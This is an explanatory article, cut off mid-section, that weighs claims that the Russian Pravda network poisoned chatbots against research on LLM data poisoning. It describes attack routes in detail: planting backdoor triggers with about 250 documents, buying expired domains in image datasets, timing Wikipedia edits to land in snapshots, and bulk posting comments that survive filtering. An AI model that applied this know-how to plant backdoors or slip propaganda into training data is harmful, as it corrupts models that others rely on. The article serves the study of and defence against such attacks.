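# What Data-Poisoning Experiments Imply About Real Campaigns to Influence Language Models

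## The claim that a campaign changed a model, and the argument from experiments

Data poisoning means deliberately placing text in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Computer scientists have studied it as a security problem since at least 2017. Since early 2025, journalists, research institutes and officials have also accused Russia of poisoning the large language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and similar chatbots by filling the web with propaganda. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that 250 planted documents could implant a hidden behaviour in models of every size tested. People who track influence campaigns now cite that number as a reason to believe the accusation. Whether the finding supports the accusation depends on how developers make a model and on what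 exactly the experimenters planted.

### How text gets into an answer

Building a language model begins with a crawl, in which automated programs fetch and store pages from the public web. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. Developers then discard much of the collected text. The large companies publish little about how they do this, but *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a 30-billion-parameter model that the Latvian company Tilde built for 34 European languages.

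Tilde's team did not crawl the web itself and took most of its text from ready-made web corpora. It first removed whole sites by address, dropping blacklisted domains, pornography, and addresses with more than four subdomains, which tend to be spam. It then removed repeated lines and paragraphs, and in most languages it discarded any document that consisted mostly of paragraphs already seen elsewhere. After that, it used crude statistical tests to discard documents with fewer than 50 words or with too many capitals or digits. This left about 1.9 trillion tokens (a token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word), and the team repeated material in the smaller languages to reach 2 trillion.

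In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from this mass of text, and most of what it can say about the world comes from this stage. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet an assistant. Later and much smaller stages, together called post-training, turn it into one. They include supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and training on people's preferences between answers. Tilde's team fine-tuned its model for translation on about 462 million tokens, roughly one for every 4,300 used in pretraining.

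An attacker can target either stage, but pretraining is more exposed because anyone can publish a web page that may end up in a model's training data, as Anthropic points out in its summary of the 250-document experiment. The attacker can plant a backdoor or a narrative shift. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, usually a rare string of characters. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor. A narrative shift is a change in how the model answers ordinary questions on a topic, and it needs no trigger. A propagandist would want a narrative shift, but Souly and colleagues planted backdoors, and their main one made models produce gibberish.

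A chatbot can also repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, a step known as retrieval, and the model then works from the pages that the search returns. These can include articles published months after its training ended. A company can block a domain from its search results at once, but it has no equally quick way to remove the influence of text that has shaped a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A link to an article published last week shows that the chatbot used retrieval, whereas an effect of training should remain when search is turned off.

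### The Pravda network and "LLM grooming"

Most of the accusation concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that only repost pro-Kremlin material. VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, exposed it in February 2024 as part of a larger system called Portal Kombat. Software copies items from Russian state media and Telegram channels, translates them, and posts them to sites aimed at particular countries and languages. A few sites are aimed at an organisation or a head of state, including NATO and Emmanuel Macron.

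The widely quoted figure for the network's output, 3.6 million articles in 2024, is an estimate from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation. Its researchers chose ten of the network's 97 sites at random and counted what each published over 48 hours in January and February 2025. They scaled up the mean of 213.4 articles per site to the whole network and a full year, which gave "more than 3.6 million". One Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, and without it the estimate would have been nearly half as large. The sample also left out the site for the United States, which published 3,474 articles in two days, and the researchers considered their total an underestimate. The website Pulse-Z reports that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue,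 a think tank, estimated about 6,000 articles a day in 2024, or 2.2 million for the year, rising to as many as 23,000 a day in May 2025. These estimates support "millions a year" but not a precise figure for 2024.

Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The American site drew 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the network's median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The sites had no search function, scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped. Because the network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project inferred that the intended audience was mostly automated, consisting of search-engine crawlers and the scrapers that collect training data. It named the technique "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model) and offered it as one of three motives that could coexist. The other two were to saturate the web so that readers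 and Wikipedia editors would find the material, and to exploit people's tendency to believe claims they have seen several times from seemingly separate sources. The project added that so large a footprint was "not necessarily effective", and that it did not know whether the builders of training sets would remove the duplicates.

Their case for the first motive is reasonable, but part of it rests on a disputed date. They date the network's creation to February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT, and treat the timing as evidence. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* reports that the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard puts the launch in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), traces the wider Portal Kombat system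 back to 2014. The operators may have found a new use for an existing network, but in that case its founding date isn't evidence of their purpose.

### The argument in four premises

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, judges that the Pravda network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models. It notes that developers can block a domain from retrieval but have no such remedy for training data. It then cites the 250-document result as showing how little text will compromise even very large models, and says that training data "has already been compromised", because DFRLab had found pages from Pravda and other state-linked sources in Common Crawl. It adds that the concentration of Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy. Together, these statements lead readers to conclude that the models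 have changed or soon will, because 250 documents are enough and the archive holds far more than that.

DFRLab's own caveats weaken much of this. Common Crawl is an archive, and its pages don't necessarily end up in any model's training data. Meta, whose Llama 3.1 405B DFRLab tested, filters and deduplicates data before training. The model's knowledge ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles were published, so DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned from them. DFRLab also could not get the model to reproduce text from Doppelgänger, an older Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived thousands of that campaign's pages before the model's cutoff.

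Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. The campaign's text entered the model's training corpus.
2. There was enough of it.
3. The laboratory threshold applies to the kind of effect claimed.
4. The effect survived into the released chatbot.

Therefore the campaign changed the model.

Any one of these can be false while the other three hold. The first is false, by design, for Tilde's model. The team's blacklist covers the Pravda domains, so the model learned nothing from pages on those domains. Bergmanis and colleagues describe compliance with European restrictions on such sites as a legal obligation. They also sorted the remaining Russian-language text into 200 topic clusters and deleted those about geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues, which made up about 5 percent of the Russian documents. As far as the team knows, nobody had filtered training data for propaganda in this way before,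 so other developers may well have let the same pages through. The network's claims can also get past a blacklist indirectly, through other sites. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst counted 1,907 links to the network in Wikipedia articles across 44 languages. A link contains only an address, but an editor who relied on the linked page may have restated its claim in the article, and training corpora commonly include Wikipedia.

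The second premise concerns the dose, or amount of poisoned text, which can be too small to change a model even when the text enters its training data. In the experiment, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough. The network posts the same article on dozens of sites, which adds many more pages than distinct texts, and deduplication is designed to remove such copies. The number of archived pages is therefore a poor guide to the dose a model received.

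Even if the network's dose was a hundred times the threshold, that would not by itself show that it changed a model. The threshold comes from models that learned to produce nonsense after a meaningless string, and the rest of the corpus gave them almost no reason to respond to that string in any other way. But the corpus contains a great deal of text about who invaded Ukraine. Anthropic itself says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for more complex behaviours. The argument depends most on the premise that it does, and reports on the network pass over this premise more often than any other.

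Finally, a change present at the end of pretraining may be gone by the time a company releases the chatbot. Souly and colleagues write that they "do not demonstrate any successful end-to-end poisoning attacks", because they did not put their pretrained models through realistic post-training. In one of their tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. This evidence does not support DFRLab's statement that only a full retrain can repair a poisoned model.

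Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who assigns each premise a probability of 70 percent, given the ones before it, should assign all four together a probability of 24 percent (0.7 to the fourth power). If the first or fourth premise is false, the campaign did not change that chatbot through training, but if the third is false, the claim could still be true and the experiment is just not evidence for it. A narrative shift might require far more text than a backdoor or, for an obscure topic, not much, and finding out would take other evidence.

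### Attempt, ingestion and effect

Much of the public discussion never reaches these premises because it conflates three claims: that a campaign tried to influence models, that its text was in their training data, and that their answers changed because of it. Site design and statements of intent are evidence about the first. The most quoted statement comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI". Dougan has his own websites, so his boast shows that the idea was in circulation but is weak evidence of what the people who run Pravda intended. Showing that the text was in the training data takes other evidence, such as finding it in a corpus or getting a model to continue an article almost word for word, as DFRLab did with a story from the state broadcaster RT. Even a perfect recital does not show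 how the model will answer an ordinary question.

Early reports merged claims about what chatbots retrieve, what they say and what they were trained on. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, wrote for NewsGuard that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which is a claim about search. In the same paragraph they wrote that 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs" of Western AI systems, which treats an estimate of what the network publishes as a statement about what chatbots say. The Russian exile outlet Meduza (2025) quoted the phrase about retrieved data under a headline about flooded training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, an entry in an incident database, then stated as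 fact that developers' training data contain the material. Its evidence was NewsGuard's audit of chatbot answers, which cannot show what the training data contain. The claim was still being made in 2026, when Mukhina's *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare* reported a warning from the head of Ukraine's drone forces that Russia floods chatbots with millions of fake articles so that they repeat Kremlin narratives as fact.

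The meaning of "LLM grooming" has drifted in the same way. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, use it only for the poisoning of training data. They contrast it with a rival explanation, data voids, which are topics that reliable outlets have covered so little that searches return other sources. Their small audit favoured the data-void explanation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, by contrast, applies "LLM grooming" to the targeting of data voids, so it counts the rival explanation as a form of grooming. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study from a NATO-accredited centre, uses the term in its title but examines which sources AI search assistants cited during the Latvian election. It attributed the pattern mainly to retrieval practices, and the Pravda network made up 1 percent of the hostile citations. Retrieval may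 well be the larger problem for voters, but a threshold for planting backdoors in pretraining does not apply to it.

To establish that training on a campaign's text changed a model, someone would have to compare the model with a copy trained the same way but without that text. Nobody outside the companies can train a second ChatGPT without the Pravda pages, and no company has published such a comparison. Researchers have instead experimented on smaller models, using text they planted themselves.

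## Expired domains and snapshot timing as ways into a dataset

Most poisoning experiments begin with the planted text already in the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023, revised 2024), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked whether an outsider could put it there. They found two weaknesses in how people assemble and share large datasets and estimated how much of each dataset an attacker could have reached, but they did not exploit either weakness. Later experimenters cite the paper as evidence that the doses they test are realistic. It therefore bears on the argument's first premise, that a campaign's text entered the training corpus.

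### Buying the addresses on a list

Maintainers of many large collections of captioned images publish a web address and a caption for each image but not the image itself, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. Anyone training a model on such a collection downloads each image from its address, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list.

In the meantime, some domains lapse. Owners only lease a domain name, and when they stop paying, anyone can take it over and serve a different image from the old address, while the caption stays as the maintainer wrote it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the later user receives a different image from the one the maintainer saw. The new owner doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, since every future download will fetch the substitute.

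To measure the exposure, the team looked up every domain in ten such datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. It counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record of it. It then checked which expired domains a registrar had for sale and calculated how many images a buyer could control for $1,000, buying the domains with the most images per dollar first. The paper's 2024 version adds three datasets released after the first version. The table shows nine of the thirteen datasets, and its last column gives minimum values.

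| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
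| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older lists are generally more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to gather, and on the day it was released, domains costing less than $1,000 already held 0.1 percent of its images. The paper's best-known figure is that, at mid-2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01 percent of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

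An old list is dangerous only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of the ten original datasets and, from August 2022, ran a server for twelve months. It logged every request and answered requests for images with an error message. About 15 million requests arrived each month. To separate real downloads from other traffic, the researchers counted an IP address only if it requested at least 90 percent of the images they controlled in a dataset, including one from each of the six domains, and if at least half of its requests to their domains were for that dataset. By this strict rule, people downloaded CC-3M at least 29 times a month and LAION-400M at least 10 times. The researchers say they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in total, though they give the period for that total as six months, not twelve.

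They also tested whether poisoning so small a share of the data could affect a model. They replaced images in a local copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match images with captions. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they took 1,000 captions containing the word and paired them all with the same unrelated image. The trained model gave that image the planted label in six of the ten cases. A second version of the attack, meant to make a safety filter reject a harmless image as indecent, worked for nine images out of ten.

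A thousand images is 0.00025 percent of the dataset, but all twenty targets shared one training run, so the total was up to 20,000 poisoned images, or about 0.005 percent. The result also resembles a backdoor more than a narrative shift, since the rest of the dataset probably taught the model very little about any one of these images.

### The search for earlier attacks

The weakness had existed for years, so Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited it. They searched for domains whose owners and images had both changed since the dataset's release. In CC-3M, for which they still had the original images, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison, which counted any change to a file, produced two more candidates, but both still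 belonged to their original owners, who had temporarily let the registration lapse.

LAION-400M was harder to check because images on the web change constantly. By August 2022, 183 million of its images differed from the originals, and about three quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one altered image. No domain showed the signs of an attack, and the team found nothing malicious when it examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered images.

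This is fairly good evidence that nobody had bought LAION-400M domains on a large scale by that date. It is weaker evidence against a small, careful attack, because the comparison measured visual similarity and would miss slightly altered images. The search did not cover Wikipedia.

### Why lapsed domains matter less for text

Split-view poisoning depends on users fetching each item themselves, and most developers of language models don't get their text this way. Common Crawl stores the text of the pages it visits, and corpora built from it contain that stored text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the tools that website owners use against AI crawlers, searched FineWeb, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. It looked for output from Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense, and found one page. The page's timestamp matched Common Crawl's capture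 to the second, so FineWeb contained exactly what the crawler had fetched. Anyone who bought that domain the next day could have changed the live page but not the copy in the corpus.

The new owner could wait for the next crawl, but would then be an ordinary publisher using a previously owned domain. The new pages may or may not pass the developers' filters. This approach lacks the certainty that made the attack on image lists so cheap, and the $60 price has no direct equivalent for a text corpus.

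### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

The second weakness concerns text. Wikipedia forbids crawlers to scrape its live site but offers complete copies for download, known as dumps or snapshots, and developers who want Wikipedia in their training data generally use these. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, often within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time will rarely be present when the copying program reaches the article. If it is present, it stays in that snapshot even after volunteers correct the live article. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for deliberately timing an edit so that it is copied before it is undone.

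In 2022, copying of English Wikipedia began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each copying its own block of articles in order of ID number, at nearly the same speed each time. The time an article was copied for one snapshot was therefore a good guide to when it would be copied for the next. Most of the researchers' predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. The true times were themselves uncertain by up to 27 minutes on average, so the researchers assumed that an attacker could predict when an article would be copied to within an hour.

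An attacker with an hour's uncertainty has to compromise. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and one made too early gives volunteers time to undo it. The team estimated the share of edits that would get through as

share captured = average over articles of (1 if the edit comes before the copy, otherwise 0) × (probability that nobody has undone it by then).

To estimate the second factor, the chance of a reversal, the researchers took all edits from January 2021 to June 2022, identified reversals by the words editors use in their comments, and measured how long after the previous edit each reversal came. About 32 percent of reversals took more than an hour. With the best single choice of timing for all articles, the final estimate was that 6.5 percent of edits would have ended up in the snapshot. This figure is much lower than 32 percent because the researchers made the pessimistic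 assumption about each factor. They assumed that the program arrived at the earliest possible moment when judging whether an edit was too late, but at the latest possible moment when calculating the chance of a reversal.

The 6.5 percent figure for poisoning Wikipedia is a success rate per attempt, though it is usually summarised as the share of Wikipedia an attacker can poison. To leave false text in 6.5 percent of the encyclopedia, someone would have to vandalise all of its roughly six million articles within the day that copying takes, which means some 70 edits a second. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that limits on editing speed and bans on offending addresses, which they left out, would likely keep a real attacker below their figure. They also left out repeated attempts on the same article, which would help the attacker. An attacker who needed only 250 altered articles, the number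 of documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, would have to make roughly 3,850 attempts at the same rate. That much vandalism is conceivable, though it would still be conspicuous.

Nobody knows how Wikipedia's volunteers would respond to such a wave. The researchers thought it unethical to test the method with false edits, so they used only public records and measured how quickly editors reverse edits under normal traffic.

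Smaller Wikipedia editions may be easier targets. The team repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found success rates from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. The rate was higher than in English for 22 of them. A smaller edition takes less time to copy and changes less between snapshots, so it is easier to predict when an article will be copied. These estimates are rougher than the English one because none of the researchers actively contributed to any edition, and they had to work out for themselves which words mark the reversal of an edit. The pattern still matters for a campaign that publishes in dozens of languages, since multilingual training sets tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia than English ones do.

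### From 6.5 percent of Wikipedia to a share of a corpus

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) defended the dose they used in most of their experiments, 0.1 percent of the pretraining tokens, by estimating how much of a dataset an attacker could poison through Wikipedia alone. They reported that Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data behind OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. If an attacker could poison 6.5 percent of Wikipedia, that would be a little under 0.28 percent of the entire dataset. They concluded that an attacker could poison "up to 0.27%", well above the 0.1 percent they used.

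The 4.3 percent appears to be a mistake. OLMo's training data come from a corpus called Dolma, and the inventory that Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, published lists 4.3 *billion* tokens for Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14 percent. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, divided the text into tokens differently and counted 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, which is again 0.14 percent. With the corrected share, the calculation becomes

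0.065 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00009, or about 0.009 percent of the corpus.

This is about a thirtieth of the published figure and about an eleventh of the 0.1 percent that Zhang and colleagues set out to justify. It is still nine times the 0.001 percent at which their simplest backdoor, which makes the model produce gibberish, survived later training. Their experiment on shifting a model's preferences, which is much closer to propaganda, used 0.1 percent.

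Some developers give Wikipedia extra weight by including it several times. In Dolma they would have to repeat it about thirty times to reach 4.3 percent. Carlini and colleagues cite two other corpora in which Wikipedia makes up a far larger share. It made up 1.5 percent of the Pile, an older public corpus, which would bring the result to almost exactly 0.1 percent. It also made up over 75 percent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google. Wikipedia's share has tended to fall as corpora have grown. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it accounts for only 0.067 percent of documents in Dolma 3, a recent successor to Dolma. They criticise earlier work, including that of Carlini and colleagues, for concentrating on such a small part of the data.

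Even 0.009 percent is too high for a realistic attack, because Zhang and colleagues treated the 6.5 percent as a percentage of tokens when it is a percentage of articles. The two are the same only if the attacker replaces the whole text of every poisoned article. A false sentence added to a long article makes up a tiny fraction of its tokens.

The correction matters much less if poisoning depends on the number of documents rather than their share of the dataset. Dolma has 6.2 million documents from Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and 6.5 percent of them is about 400,000, or about 1,600 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. If a fixed number of documents is enough, Wikipedia could therefore still be a serious way into the dataset, even at the lower share. We need separate evidence that a fixed number is enough for narratives.

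### Defences, and what Wikipedia has changed

A simple remedy for split-view poisoning is to publish a hash of each image with its address. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so the downloading program can discard any file that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, CC-3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets, including LAION-400M, began to publish hashes. The team also added optional hash checking to img2dataset, the program that appeared to be behind about three quarters of the requests to the team's server.

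Reviewers at the security conference that accepted the paper objected that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing. The reply was that every large dataset of the past decade had lacked it, and that three more had come out without it since the paper was first posted. Maintainers also have a reason to hesitate to require matching fingerprints. Of CC-3M's 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. Most of the others had changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. A user who insists on a match loses two thirds of the dataset, and LAION-400M's maintainers made the check optional.

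Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia's snapshots are made. The first was to copy articles in random order over a full day, so that an attacker could not predict when a given article would be copied. As reversals took 2.5 hours on average, they calculated that this would protect 89.5 percent of articles. The second was to hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. About half of reversals come within five minutes and 90 percent within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism that gets through by four fifths. Both proposals depend on someone noticing the false edit, so they would work less well on articles that few people watch.

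The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since changed its procedure, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it stopped making the mid-month copy and began publishing a new set of files alongside the old ones, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) on Wikimedia Phabricator, the Foundation's public task tracker. The new files draw on an internal table of every page's current text, which the Foundation updates daily (Wikimedia Phabricator, *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1*). *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, also on Phabricator, gives the purpose as guaranteeing a reliable service and retiring part of the old system. None of these records mentions a random order or a waiting period.

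An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two. The 6.5 percent estimate can't be applied directly to the new files, because it depends on the order in which the old programs processed the articles. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page directs users to the new files, but one of the engineers confirmed in the tracker that there was no plan to stop the older job that produces the file of articles. A developer who uses that file may still be exposed to the 2022 weakness.

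The new files also come with checksums, which are hashes of the whole download. Users can detect a damaged or altered file with them, but not a false edit that was in the article when it was copied, because the hash is computed from a file that already includes the edit.

### From an opening to a campaign

The Pravda network, as its investigators describe it, uses neither of these methods. It posts copied articles on its own domains and leaves them there. Fingerprints and delayed snapshots would not stop it, since its pages carry propaganda from the start and don't need to be swapped later. But like any ordinary publisher, the network lacks the near-certainty about a dataset's contents that both methods offered, which came from knowing either that an address was already on the list or when it would be copied.

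The work of Carlini and colleagues adds very little to the probability that the Pravda network's text entered a particular model's training data, because lapsed domains and predictable snapshots existed whether or not any campaign used them. The paper does show that an outsider can tamper with datasets of this size. Anyone who dismissed data poisoning because they thought this was impossible should take it more seriously, but the paper adds almost nothing about Pravda for readers who already accepted that anyone can publish a web page.

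Such a campaign could still use Wikipedia by making edits that last, since these appear in every later snapshot. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) studied a group of animal-welfare advocates who made 125 edits to 115 articles. One of the paper's three authors belongs to the group. The edits were factual, had sources and followed Wikipedia's rules, so the advocates did not need to time them to enter a snapshot before volunteers could remove them.

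The study's evidence that these edits influence models is limited. The authors further trained a small Llama model on 118 passages from the edits, and it became 32 percent better at predicting text on animal welfare than a copy trained on random Wikipedia passages. Training on a subject usually helps a model predict more text on that subject, and the authors concede that they would need a comparison with animal-welfare writing by other people. The group's passages also made up half of the training set in the main test of influence, but they would be a tiny part of pretraining data. The authors measured prediction and did not examine what a chatbot tells its users.

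Even so, lasting edits are a more plausible model for Pravda than timed vandalism, because Wikipedia articles already contain many links to the network. The network's own pages can enter a dataset only if an ordinary crawl picks them up and they pass the developers' filters.

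## How much planted text survives crawling and filtering

The inclusion probability of a text placed on the web is the chance that it ends up in a model's final training corpus. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate this probability and applied it to reader comments on articles and blog posts. A propagandist could use existing software to post such comments in bulk on thousands of other people's sites. The team estimated a comment's inclusion probability at about 0.13 percent.

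### The estimate for comments

HALFLIFE breaks the probability into three factors, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(inclusion) = P(the page accepts outside text) × P(the text survives crawling and extraction) × P(the page passes the filters).

For the first factor, the team searched 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl release for traces of commenting software. It found comments on 3.4 percent of them.

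For the second factor, the researchers took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced the comments with planted questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. They used copies because posting on real sites could have harmed the owners and readers. They then ran a standard extraction program, which keeps a page's main text and discards menus and other clutter. The planted text survived 71.9 percent of the time.

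The third factor came from the filters behind the Dolma 3 corpus. Rules about length, repetition and symbols let through 28.8 percent of the pages. A check for English passed 40.4 percent of those, and a program that scores quality passed 47.1 percent of what remained, which leaves 5.5 percent. The result is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

The paper's introduction gives 0.15 percent instead, but the difference is too small to matter here. To get *n* poisoned documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try about *n* divided by this probability. For the 250 documents of the backdoor experiment, that is roughly 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million pages and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

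An "attempt" in this calculation is a page drawn at random from the crawl, and most such pages have no comments. An attacker would skip those. On a page that does have comments, the chance of inclusion is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4 percent, so 250 included documents would take about 6,300 posted comments. Only 3.4 percent of pages have comments, and many sites require an account to post one. In a larger count by the same team, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23 percent, had a form that anyone could use. At these rates, an attacker would have to search about 820,000 pages to find 6,300 open ones.

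Even 6,300 is probably too low. The team acknowledges that sites may have bot defences that aren't visible in a stored page. The estimate also starts from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, but a real comment enters the archive only if the crawler returns after someone posts it.

Better writing does not seem to help the attacker much. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed the filters, but the rewritten comments did not survive significantly more often. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a comment is only a small part of a page. The filters also don't check whether a comment is true, and one that got through claimed that gravity does not exist in Australia.

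A page with a single 37-word comment counts as one poisoned document, however long the page is. The attack therefore needs few comments if its success depends on the number of poisoned documents, but many more if it depends on their share of tokens. Graf and colleagues shifted the preferences of small models by poisoning as little as 0.001 percent of tokens. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) gives the size of Dolma 3 as about 6 trillion tokens, and 0.001 percent of that is 60 million. At around 50 tokens a comment, the attacker would need 1.2 million comments in the corpus, and would have to post about 30 million for that many to survive crawling and filtering.

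### Advertisements and rewriting

Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but Graf and colleagues found that this route fails at the second factor. They examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in the same crawl. About 93 percent were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement, because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's JavaScript, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it.

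The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most ad slots now filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents stay separate from the page's own text. About 5.6 percent contained readable text, but it was all Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, and none came from an advertiser. The study covered only ads that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which publishers put on the page themselves.

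Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To see how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages that had passed every filter, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. Planted gibberish survived in 1.2 percent of documents. In examples meant to make a model answer harmful requests, the harmful content survived in 70 percent of cases but the trigger in only 6.7 percent. Claims that one company or product is better than its rival survived in 65.3 percent.

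If a developer trained only on rewritten text, an attacker would need about 285,000 random pages, instead of 190,000, for 250 preference claims to survive. For 250 pieces of gibberish to survive, the attacker would need more than 15 million. Rewriting therefore defends well against the kind of backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted, but poorly against propaganda, which consists of ordinary claims in ordinary sentences.

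### The same text in different pipelines

All these figures come from one set of filters, and another developer's filters can keep a very different share of planted text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the output of several anti-AI tools on reconstructions of the pipelines that turned Common Crawl into three public training corpora, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM. One of the tools, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers fluent technical prose with deliberate errors. The table gives the share of documents that survived.

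| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's false technical prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Nonsense from Nepenthes, the crawler trap | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The survival rate of the same false prose varies by a factor of about 500, for reasons unrelated to its errors. Most removals came from a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter, which technical writing often breaks. FineWeb's filters removed a larger share of genuine documentation than of the fake. Small formatting details can also determine whether a page survives. Of the nonsense pages they built themselves, 91.9 percent passed FineWeb's filters, but only 16.4 percent passed after the researchers removed the full stops at the ends of paragraphs.

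Simulated filtering of this kind seems to predict fairly well how much text survives in real corpora. The researchers' version of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3 percent of the Nepenthes pages that Common Crawl had archived. Two of the crawls that went into the real FineWeb contained 36 such pages, so at that rate about one would survive, and the real FineWeb kept one of them.

### Real campaigns in Common Crawl

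DFRLab searched Common Crawl's archive for pages from known influence operations. The archive held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab attributes the increase partly to the sitemap that the site's operators publish. A sitemap lists a site's pages, which makes the whole site easy for crawlers to collect. The crawler also began to visit more often in late 2024, probably because Common Crawl's rating of the domain had risen.

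DFRLab notes that forty thousand pages is a small number beside the roughly two billion in each monthly release. The site was also growing much faster than the archived part of it. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), written for CheckFirst, reports that the network as a whole has published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages.

Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other names, did worse because its articles, like the advertisements, load through JavaScript. Common Crawl had archived many of its sites, but every page that DFRLab checked was missing the article text. The sites' paid press releases don't depend on JavaScript, and their text did reach the archive.

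DFRLab then tried to find out whether any of this had gone from the archive into a model. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, the version of Meta's model before post-training, because a chatbot's later training hides what the underlying model would write. The researchers entered the opening sentence of an article and looked at whether the model continued with the rest of the real text. The model's knowledge ends too early for a fair test of Pravda, so they used older material:

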